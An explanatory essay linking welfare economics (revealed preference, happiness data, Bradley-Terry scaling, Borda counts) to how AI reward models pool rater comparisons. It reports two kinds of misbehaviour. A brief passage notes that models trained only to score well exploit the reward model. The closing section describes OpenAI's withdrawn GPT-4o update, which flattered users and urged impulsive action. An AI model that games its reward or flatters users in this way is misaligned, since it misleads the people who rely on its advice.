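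Participants made hypothetical choices and predicted their own happiness, so the study doesn't show what people would do or how they would feel afterwards. Asking the same people both questions may also have exaggerated the gap, which averaged 10.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 when different people answered each question. But each person made both judgments with the same beliefs about the two jobs, so ignorance of what the jobs are like can't explain why the answers differ, as it could in a comparison of real choices with later happiness.

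The remaining gap has two possible explanations. People may care about more than their own happiness, in which case the student who chooses the practical career may not be making a mistake. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index*, this possibility led Benjamin and his colleagues to question whether happiness drives choices. Or people may give too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as salaries, a tendency that the psychologist Christopher Hsee and others have called "lay rationalism". The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The importance of purpose and control suggests that the first is at least partly right, though a preference for one's family's happiness need not be about one's own welfare.

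### Paying people to leave Facebook

In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues observed people's real choices and asked them afterwards how they felt. They asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose some of the roughly 1,700 people who asked for less than $102 and paid them to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

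People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent more time both with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held somewhat less polarised political views. They scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than people who had stayed, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Weeks later they were still using Facebook less, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

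A typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month, so by the usual economic measure, losing it without payment would make that user about $100 worse off. The people who gave it up felt slightly better. Afterwards they asked for less money to give it up again, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it, or had been using it partly out of habit. But people also use Facebook to follow the news and keep up with friends, and they may reasonably value those things even if using it makes them feel a little worse.

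The experiment is limited because it left out the people who wanted the most money to leave Facebook, and because participants knew whether they had left and reported their own well-being. Many individuals could also have been worse off despite an average gain of this size. Allcott and a larger group of researchers reported similar but smaller effects in 2025, from experiments with about 35,000 users before the 2020 presidential election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on an index of emotional state than people who left for only one week, and for Instagram the difference was 0.04. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the effect is small.

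### Does economics need to know how people feel?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that such findings do not threaten standard economics. In their view, economics and psychology address different questions and use different evidence. Economic theories predict choices, so only choices can count against them. A utility function does not describe anything in the brain, and evidence about pleasure cannot refute a theory that is not about pleasure. Economists define welfare by what people choose, and use it to study how well institutions serve the goals people already have. Gul and Pesendorfer did not think it was an economist's job to improve those goals, as a therapist might.

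This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the cold-water experiment disproves the theory of choice, because somebody who always prefers the longer trial has a consistent ranking. The experiment does show that knowing how people felt can help predict what they will choose, since those whose pain had eased were much more likely to want the long trial again. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept this, as long as the prediction is about choices and economists test it against choices.

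Their reply does not show that people benefit from getting what they choose. They can define "welfare" by choices, as a technical term, but a minister who hears that a reform will raise welfare will think it will improve people's lives, and will treat that as a reason to adopt it. To give the minister that reason, an economist has to add Hausman and McPherson's conditions, that people knew what they were choosing and were choosing for their own good. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on what people believe and feel, which a list of their choices does not show.

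## Where did AI reward models get their idea of preference?

A reward model also starts from a list of choices, which developers collect because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. People can recognise when the robot has done it well, but it is unclear how to calculate a score from the robot's sensors.

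### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard procedure for a chatbot, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from examples how to answer questions, and have it write two or more answers to the same question.
2. A rater reads the answers and marks which is better.
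3. Developers train a reward model on many such comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, which turns a question and an answer into a single number.
4. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI used about 33,000 questions to train the reward model and about 31,000 to train the language model against it. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the language model changes too much from its original version, because a model trained only to score well learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

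The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(r_b − r_a)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. For each comparison, developers calculate a loss,

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

and adjust the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, printed the formula with the two scores the wrong way round. A reward model trained on that version would learn to give higher scores to the answers that raters rejected. Lambert's later book has them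 in the right order.

### Thurstone's scale

The formula comes from psychology and statistics. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how to build a scale from judgments such as "heavier" or "better". He had in mind comparisons of weights, shades of grey, handwriting, children's drawings and school compositions. People who compare similar things many times contradict themselves, and Thurstone used these contradictions to measure distances on the scale. He supposed that a composition strikes a judge as a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others. The better of two compositions then wins nearly every time if they are far apart on the scale but often loses if they are close, so the proportion of wins shows how far apart they are.

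Like Edgeworth's hedonimeter, Thurstone's law drew on Fechner's psychophysics, but Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim to describe a real quantity in the mind. He let readers call the process in the judge "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical".

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive strength. If A has a strength of 20 and B a strength of 7.4, A's chance of winning is 20 / (20 + 7.4), or 73 per cent. The natural logarithms of the strengths are the scores in the formula above. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same rule from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

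Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry, Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard for their formula, and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to choose between the two. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

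"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Hicks and Allen had also confined themselves to "better" and "worse", but they did so because they thought behaviour could reveal nothing more.

Thurstone once applied his methods to economics. In 1931 he published the answers of one person who had compared many imaginary combinations of hats, shoes and overcoats, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes against six hats and nine pairs. He fitted indifference curves to the answers about hats and shoes and about hats and overcoats, then used them to predict the answers about shoes and overcoats fairly well. Pareto had proposed drawing indifference curves in much the same way. In 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and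 Milton Friedman objected that the choices were hypothetical. They argued that people can't know how they would choose between goods they won't receive, so their answers are worthless as evidence.

This objection applies only partly to the people who rate AI outputs. Both answers are on the screen, so the rater does not have to imagine them. But the rater usually did not ask the question and will not use the answer. Companies generally give raters detailed instructions about which styles and values to prioritise, and Lambert and colleagues ask whether raters follow these instructions or their own values. The rater is therefore more like a teacher marking two essays than a shopper choosing a loaf. Thurstone's method suits the teacher's task because it works for any attribute that one item can have more of than another. But Hicks used "preference" to mean a person's ranking of what they wanted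 for themselves, and the teacher does not report that.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Economists have also used the Bradley-Terry formula, but they derived it differently. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden divided the utility of each option into a part that an economist can estimate, r, and a part that only the chooser knows, e. People take a over b whenever

r_a + e_a > r_b + e_b.

If the hidden parts vary independently and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then the probability of choosing a is 1/(1 + exp(r_b − r_a)).

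In 1987 John Rust extended this approach to choices with later consequences. The chooser in Rust's model maximises the expected value of

r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward in the next period, and β a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a β of about 0.95. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists used such a model to study Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Danish data contained few examples of lower taxes, so the economists first estimated what car buyers wanted, and then calculated how those buyers would respond to a tax cut.

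In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain a given behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In the largest published application of the inverse method that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

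Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome had a reward of zero, anything a person did would be optimal. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, as Afriat did for purchases.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces a genealogy from McFadden through Rust to the popular maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning, and then to recent methods of training chatbots. But Rawat and Rust write that the econometric and computer-science methods arose independently and converged on similar mathematics, so the genealogy is better evidence of mathematical resemblance than of borrowing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also presents the econometric and computer-science methods as separate traditions that produce the same rule for choice.

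Researchers who use the same formula disagree about why people are inconsistent. Econometricians assume that people always take the option they rank highest, and look unpredictable only because an observer cannot see e. In maximum-entropy models, the person receives a bonus for varying their choices, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about varying them. Thurstone thought that the judge's impression fluctuates, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes. If raters prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, the other 27 per cent may reflect any of these, or lasting differences between raters, and the percentages do not show which.

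Russell later proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He draws openly on economics, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility and Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities. In 2016 he and three colleagues had described a similar idea as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

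Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as a special case of this game, in which the person can only state preferences between clips, but they did not say they had derived it from the game. They mentioned Ng and Russell's method as an alternative for tasks that people can demonstrate, though it would not help with a robot whose body is nothing like ours. Their system used uncertainty less than Russell would like. They trained several reward models and showed raters the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but the robot maximised the models' average score.

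### Order in, distances out

A rater's mark is only ordinal, but the gaps between scores have a definite size. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, and B to answer C 88 per cent of the time. The odds are then 2.7 to 1 for A over B and 7.3 to 1 for B over C. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it is about 1 between A and B and about 2 between B and C. A therefore scores about 3 points above C, so raters should prefer A to C about 95 per cent of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two.

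The sizes of the gaps between reward scores come from the raters' inconsistency. If everybody always preferred A to B and B to C, the data would contain only an order, and the loss would keep falling as the gaps grew without limit. Raters may see a given pair of answers only once, so the reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how often raters would prefer one to the other.

The table shows what happens to the predictions when someone changes the scores without changing their order.

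| Scores of A, B and C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 103, 102, 100 (add 100) | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 6, 4, 0 (double) | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 9, 4, 0 (square) | 99% | 98% | 99.99% |

Pareto would have treated all four rows as the same utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the first two are equivalent, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores. Developers could even add a different amount to the scores for each question, since raters compare answers to the same question. A poem with a score of 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a medical answer with a score of 3. But the unit is not arbitrary, unlike the unit of utilities from gambles. An answer with a one-point lead wins 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the scores would change the predictions unless developers also halved the gap inside the formula.

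These sizes affect how the language model behaves, because it is trained to get a high *average* score. This training favours a certain B over an even chance of A or C if B's score is above the average of the other two. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, B is better, by 2 to 1.5, but if they score 9, 4 and 0, the gamble is better, by 4.5 to 4. A chatbot faces this kind of choice when it is unsure of a fact and can give either a cautious answer or a confident one that will turn out to be excellent or useless. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would have asked people to choose between gambles. Raters only compare finished answers, so the scores inferred from their comparisons aren't guaranteed to be the right numbers to average.

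The effect of the penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on the sizes of the scores. Rawat shows that ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results so they add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start, the one that scores a point higher becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when λ is 1, and 7.4 times when λ is 0.5. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

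### If the formula is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judgments of every answer are equally noisy. Thurstone made the same assumption in one version of his own law, which he recommended only for "rather coarse scaling". *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of his 1927 papers, gives an example of what can go wrong. Specimens A, B and C increase in quality, and impressions of each vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of the one before. The gap in quality between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, yet judges prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B just as often. A Bradley-Terry model would give both gaps the same size, 0.9.

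The sizes of the gaps also depend on how developers treat mistakes. In the basic formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, and assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. If we apply their assumption to the same percentages as before, the gap between A and B grows from 1 to 1.1 and the gap between B and C from 2 to 2.5. The predicted chance that A beats C falls from 95 to 93 per cent.

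Some patterns of preference fit no set of scores. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73 per cent of the time, a Bradley-Terry model can do no better than give all three the same score and predict 50 per cent for every pair. The strong axiom rules out the same kind of cycle in purchases. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his method's unit "frankly subjective" but considered it a strength that the method still allowed formal checks of internal consistency. Developers can make the same check by asking raters to compare A directly with C.

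Even when the predictions are accurate, the gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently raters prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer a recipe without a glaring spelling mistake to the same recipe with one, so the gap will be large even though the mistake hardly matters. If one of two medical answers contains a dangerous error that most raters miss, raters may split almost evenly, and the gap will be close to zero.

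### What alignment papers mean by values

AI researchers often treat these preferences as if they were human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

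| Finding | Share of papers | How often the readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It can look low when most papers get the same answer, but 0.22 is still weak support for the 79 per cent figure. The 82 per cent figure is more secure. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85 per cent, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70 per cent. The readers agreed 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper recognises one basic value or several.

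Smart and colleagues built their sample from four influential papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues and OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. They collected 576 papers that cited these four and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Three of the original four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them are especially likely to rely on preferences. The survey is good evidence that preferences dominate this part of the field, but it can't show what share of alignment research as a whole relies on them. The figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who trains a model against a reward is maximising that reward.

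Smart and colleagues write that the decision to substitute preferences for values is "based on revealed preference theory from economics". Their survey counts how many papers use preferences, which does not show where the idea came from. The sources of the 2017 method suggest a different origin. Christiano and colleagues took their formula from psychologists and statisticians, and their raters stated which clip was better rather than revealing a preference through what they bought, as Samuelson's shoppers did. Lambert and colleagues say that even inverse reinforcement learning, which is much closer to revealed preference, rarely appears in the literature on human feedback. They think this is mainly because of the engineering path the human feedback method took.

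Economics deserves more credit for the aim of the training than for the formula. Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of maximising a numerical measure of what is good through Bentham, Frank Ramsey, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, and also through control engineering, where the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to maximise a total over many steps. The word "reward" came from experiments on animal learning. Their timeline separates direct technical development from looser conceptual links, a sensible distinction for economics too. Economists had long described people as maximising utility, and Russell deliberately brought that description into AI. But a developer could build a reward model from Thurstone's psychology and Bellman's mathematics without having read Samuelson or Hicks.

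### Do developers still train this way?

Human comparisons were central to training when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but by September 2026 Lambert described them as one part of a longer process. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks whether an answer is correct or whether code runs, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards for most of the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, then added reward models trained on general preferences in the last stage. Some newer systems combine what several specialist models have learned into one model. Leading companies do not publish their full methods, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much training still depends on preferences.

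Some developers have also dropped the separate reward model but kept the Bradley-Terry formula. In direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, the language model learns directly from the comparisons. An answer's score is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. This score leaves out an unknown amount. The amount is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when the formula takes the difference between two answers' scores. Because the method uses the same formula, it makes the same assumptions about preference as a separate reward model does.

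The source of the comparisons is also changing. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. Other developers have a model label the pairs without such a list. The formula and the loss can stay the same, but, as Rawat points out, the preferences in the data no longer come from any sample of people. They depend on the principles the developers wrote and on how the developers trained the labelling model.

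## Do reward models compare people without saying so?

Developers usually train one reward model on labels from many people, without telling the model who gave which label. If the raters share a standard and differ only through mistakes, a single score can average out the mistakes, as Thurstone's scale did. But raters may also disagree because they want different things, and a single score then has to favour some over others. The ordinalists would not settle such disagreements by adding up different people's satisfactions. According to Lambert and colleagues, one unstated premise of training on human feedback is that one model can represent many users "by aggregating and comparing individual utilities".

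### One score for 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to the same question. Fifty-five rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. An economist who accepted only Pareto improvements could rank B above C, because everyone prefers B, but couldn't rank A against either. Kaldor's test wouldn't help, because the labels don't show what anyone would pay or accept as compensation.

A reward model ranks all three. The table shows the scores that best fit the labels if raters compare every pair equally often, with A's score set to zero.

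| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that B beats A 63 per cent of the time and beats C 82 per cent of the time. In fact, most raters prefer A to B, and B always beats C. The two predictions still average 72.5 per cent, which is B's actual average win rate, and the averages for A and C are also right.

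This happens for any set of labels that a finite set of scores fits best:

1. If an answer's predicted average win rate is below its actual one, raising its score reduces the loss. If the prediction is too high, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the two rates are therefore equal for every answer.
2. Of two answers, the one with the higher score has the higher predicted average win rate, because it does better against every third answer and should beat the other more than half the time.
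3. The scores therefore put the answers in the order of their actual average win rates.

Borda's voting method gives this order, since B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. Dividing each score by the maximum of 200 gives the win rates in the table.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training produces a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in ways the model cannot see. Their proof assumes unlimited labels, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score. The mathematics is older, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026)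 credits a 2009 paper by Anderson and others alongside Siththaranjan and colleagues.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model on artificial data, in which some options gave half the people a large benefit and the other half nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and diverged from the average benefit.

### What later work added

Whether A or B scores higher depends on how often C appears. Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool, and count an answer drawn against itself as a tie. If C makes up a share c of the pool, B's average win rate exceeds A's by 0.5c − 0.05, so B scores higher only if C makes up more than a tenth of the pool. A language model that wrote many near-copies of C would therefore raise B's score relative to A's, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's independence condition rules out this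 dependence on a third option.

Developers can also get a different ranking from the same raters by changing how they record the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's choice. In the example, A would then win both its comparisons and rank first.

A real reward model also can't set each answer's score independently, because it calculates scores from features that answers share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that standard training can make such a model rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. The same weights determine all the gaps between scores, so training may contradict a unanimous judgment to fit other comparisons better.

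This kind of training therefore does not always respect even the unanimous gains that Hicks relied on. The proof shows that such failures can occur, but not how often. Large reward models often learn their features as well as the weights, though Halpern and colleagues report that researchers have extended the result to some richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that violates unanimity and majority preference less often than the standard one.

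### Pooling as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare each label to a vote. An official who counts every ballot equally assumes that voters are entitled to the same say, not that they care equally about the result. If pooled labels are votes, the reward model does not compare people's satisfaction. Robbins would have had no scientific objection, though he would have wanted developers to present equal votes as a political or ethical choice.

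This interpretation suits the raters' task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that raters usually judge answers against a standard such as helpfulness. A panel of judges can vote on the best cake without anyone adding up how much each judge enjoyed it.

To defend pooling as a fair vote, developers would have to give raters an equal say, which ordinary labelling does not guarantee. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs casts a hundred times as many votes as one who labels ten. Developers would also need to justify letting these raters decide for everyone who will use the system, and using Borda's method rather than majority rule.

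Borda's method also rewards tactical voting. If the 55 raters who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 45 per cent and C's would rise to 50, so A would come first with 55. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in how a chatbot behaves might have more.

Another difficulty is that an election only has to produce a winner or a ranking, whereas developers use the sizes of the scores to train the language model. Suppose A and B start equally likely. Under the ideal training described earlier, B's lead of 0.53 makes it 1.7 times as likely as A if the weight λ on the penalty for change is 1, and about 200 times as likely if λ is 0.1. Someone who defends the scores as the result of a vote also has to explain why a 55 to 45 split should produce either ratio.

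### Pooling as a sum of satisfactions

Developers may instead want the score to show how well an answer satisfies people on average. Using the Borda count then involves comparing people. Moving from A to B takes each of the 55 raters down one step in their ranking and each of the other 45 up two. B wins because the 90 steps up outnumber the 55 steps down, but this is a reason to prefer B only if a step is worth the same to everyone.

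Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. The Borda count replaces each person's utility from an answer with the share of answers they rank below it, counting ties as half, and then averages these shares across people. Nitzan and Nitzan observe in *Balancing Democracy* that such a method implies utilities that are cardinal and comparable between people, but that depend only on rank, so each rank carries the same utility for everyone.

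Hicks had called equal weights just one possible system, and here they are applied to amounts of satisfaction that come from the rankings alone. The next table gives two populations, each with the same split of 55 and 45 raters, and we suppose that their satisfaction can be compared.

| | Satisfaction of each of the 55 from A, B, C | Satisfaction of each of the 45 from A, B, C | Total from A | Total from B |
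|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 550 | 945 |
| Second population | 10, 1, 0 | 9, 10, 9.5 | 955 | 505 |

If people always choose what satisfies them more, both populations produce the same labels and reward scores, even though B gives more total satisfaction in the first population and A gives more in the second. Hicks complained that when Marshall and Pigou combined people's gains, they ignored how much more money matters to the poor, so their method could produce results whose significance "remains quite uncertain". A pooled score has the same problem if developers treat it as a measure of total satisfaction.

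Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores still rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This assumption might hold for small differences of taste in phrasing. It doesn't hold in the example, because the majority would then also prefer the answer with the higher average utility, and majority preference would agree with the Borda count about A and B, which it doesn't.

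Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make a weaker assumption, that people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that each pattern of departures is as common as its opposite. The majority's choice in each pair then has the higher average utility, which would put A first. In a test on simulated people, their method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The method is useful if the assumption is roughly true, but one label from each rater isn't enough to check it.

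Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the assumption seems unlikely to hold. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from rich families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the pooled labels therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

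This result is correct as a vote, though harsh. Critics who call it a loss of welfare have to judge that the poorer students lose more than the richer ones gain, which is the kind of comparison Pigou made and Robbins excluded from science. That comparison is easy to accept here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement.

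### Consistency as a hidden weight

So far, each rater has always given the same answer to the same question. Real raters are less consistent, and this affects how much influence they have. Suppose two equally large groups judge answers D and E. People in the first group choose D 90 per cent of the time, and people in the second choose E 60 per cent of the time. If everyone voted for their usual choice, the result would be a tie. In the pooled labels, however, D wins 65 per cent of the time, a lead of 0.62 points, because the first group is more consistent.

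Aouad and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that standard training *discounts* confident people, because they compare it with a different standard, the average of everyone's own utilities. A reward model trained only on the first group would put D ahead by 2.2 points, and one trained only on the second would put E ahead by 0.4. These average to a lead of 0.9 for D, but pooling the groups gives only 0.62. If the first group chose D 99.99 per cent of the time, the average lead would rise to 4.4 but the pooled lead only to 0.85, because the group's share of choices for D cannot exceed 100 per cent. Consistent raters therefore have more influence than in a simple vote, but less than if developers fitted a scale to each person and averaged the results.

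Which of these is fairer depends on why some people are more consistent. Aouad and colleagues describe the most consistent people as those who care most strongly "or have the most informed opinion". Inconsistent raters might be nearly indifferent, but they might also be tired or unsure what the instructions mean. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability number for each rater, so that the chance of preferring D to E depends on

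reliability × (score of D − score of E).

The labels reveal only the product of how large a difference the rater sees and how reliably they judge it. A small product may mean that the rater sees little difference between D and E, or that they see a large one but judge unreliably. This is a new form of Jevons's doubt. If one person felt every difference twice as strongly as another, but the first person's judgments also fluctuated twice as much, both would give the same labels with the same frequency. Developers can separate strength of feeling from reliability by assuming that everyone shares the same underlying scores, but that rules out the disagreement they wanted to study.

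To settle such comparisons, Edgeworth suggested in 1881 using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit for Bentham's sum, according to *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018). If every noticeable step counts the same, a person who can distinguish more steps between two outcomes has more weight in choosing between them. Averaging raters' separate Bradley-Terry scales has a similar effect, because the more reliably a rater distinguishes two answers, the larger the gap between the answers' scores on that rater's scale. Edgeworth chose his unit as an ethical principle, whereas developers get theirs from a statistical formula.

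In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the weights openly. They write that standard training "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine conflicting preferences. Their method represents each person's utility separately, gives each person an explicit weight, and can also limit how much harm any individual or group suffers. This is close to Bergson and Samuelson's approach.

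Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem does not guarantee equal weights, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also notes. Wojtowicz and colleagues take the scale of each person's utility from the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats more consistent choices as larger differences in utility. A person who chooses more consistently therefore counts for more, even if everyone is given a weight of 1.

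## Do reward models treat what people choose as good for them?

If one person supplied every label, nobody would have to weigh one rater against another, and the scores would record what that person approved of. To conclude that a high-scoring answer is also good for somebody, a developer would still have to assume that people approve of what benefits them. Hicks made much the same assumption when he equated "preferred" with "better off". How safe the assumption is depends on who gives the approval and when.

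### Raters and users

Paid raters receive instructions on what to judge. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues give a typical question, based on OpenAI's work on InstructGPT: "How well do these responses follow the provided instructions?" They call the raters' verdicts judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", since a thing can be good of its kind without being good for anybody. If a user asks for the quickest way to borrow £5,000, a clear and accurate list of lenders is a good answer, but a rater can follow the instructions perfectly without considering whether the loan is good for the user.

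Users supply a different kind of data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and looks at how often they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two side-by-side answers they pick, and how they use the product. This is closer to Samuelson's revealed preference, because the people who judge the answers also asked the questions. But users don't have to give up anything or reject an alternative to click thumbs-up, so it is more like complimenting the cook than buying a meal. Going back to a chatbot every evening is more like buying something, because it uses time that the person could have spent in other ways.

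Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and start a business. A rater sees only the text of the answer. A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the advice before acting on it. Six months later the user may be happily self-employed or out of work, but the label stays the same. Return visits do extend over months, but they are an ambiguous sign of whether the chatbot helped. Users have less reason to come back if it solved their problem than if it prolonged it, and some may return out of habit, as some Facebook users seem to.

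### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". (Sycophancy is the usual name for an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.)

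OpenAI's second explanation says that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also made more use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, which may have made the flattery worse.

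Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

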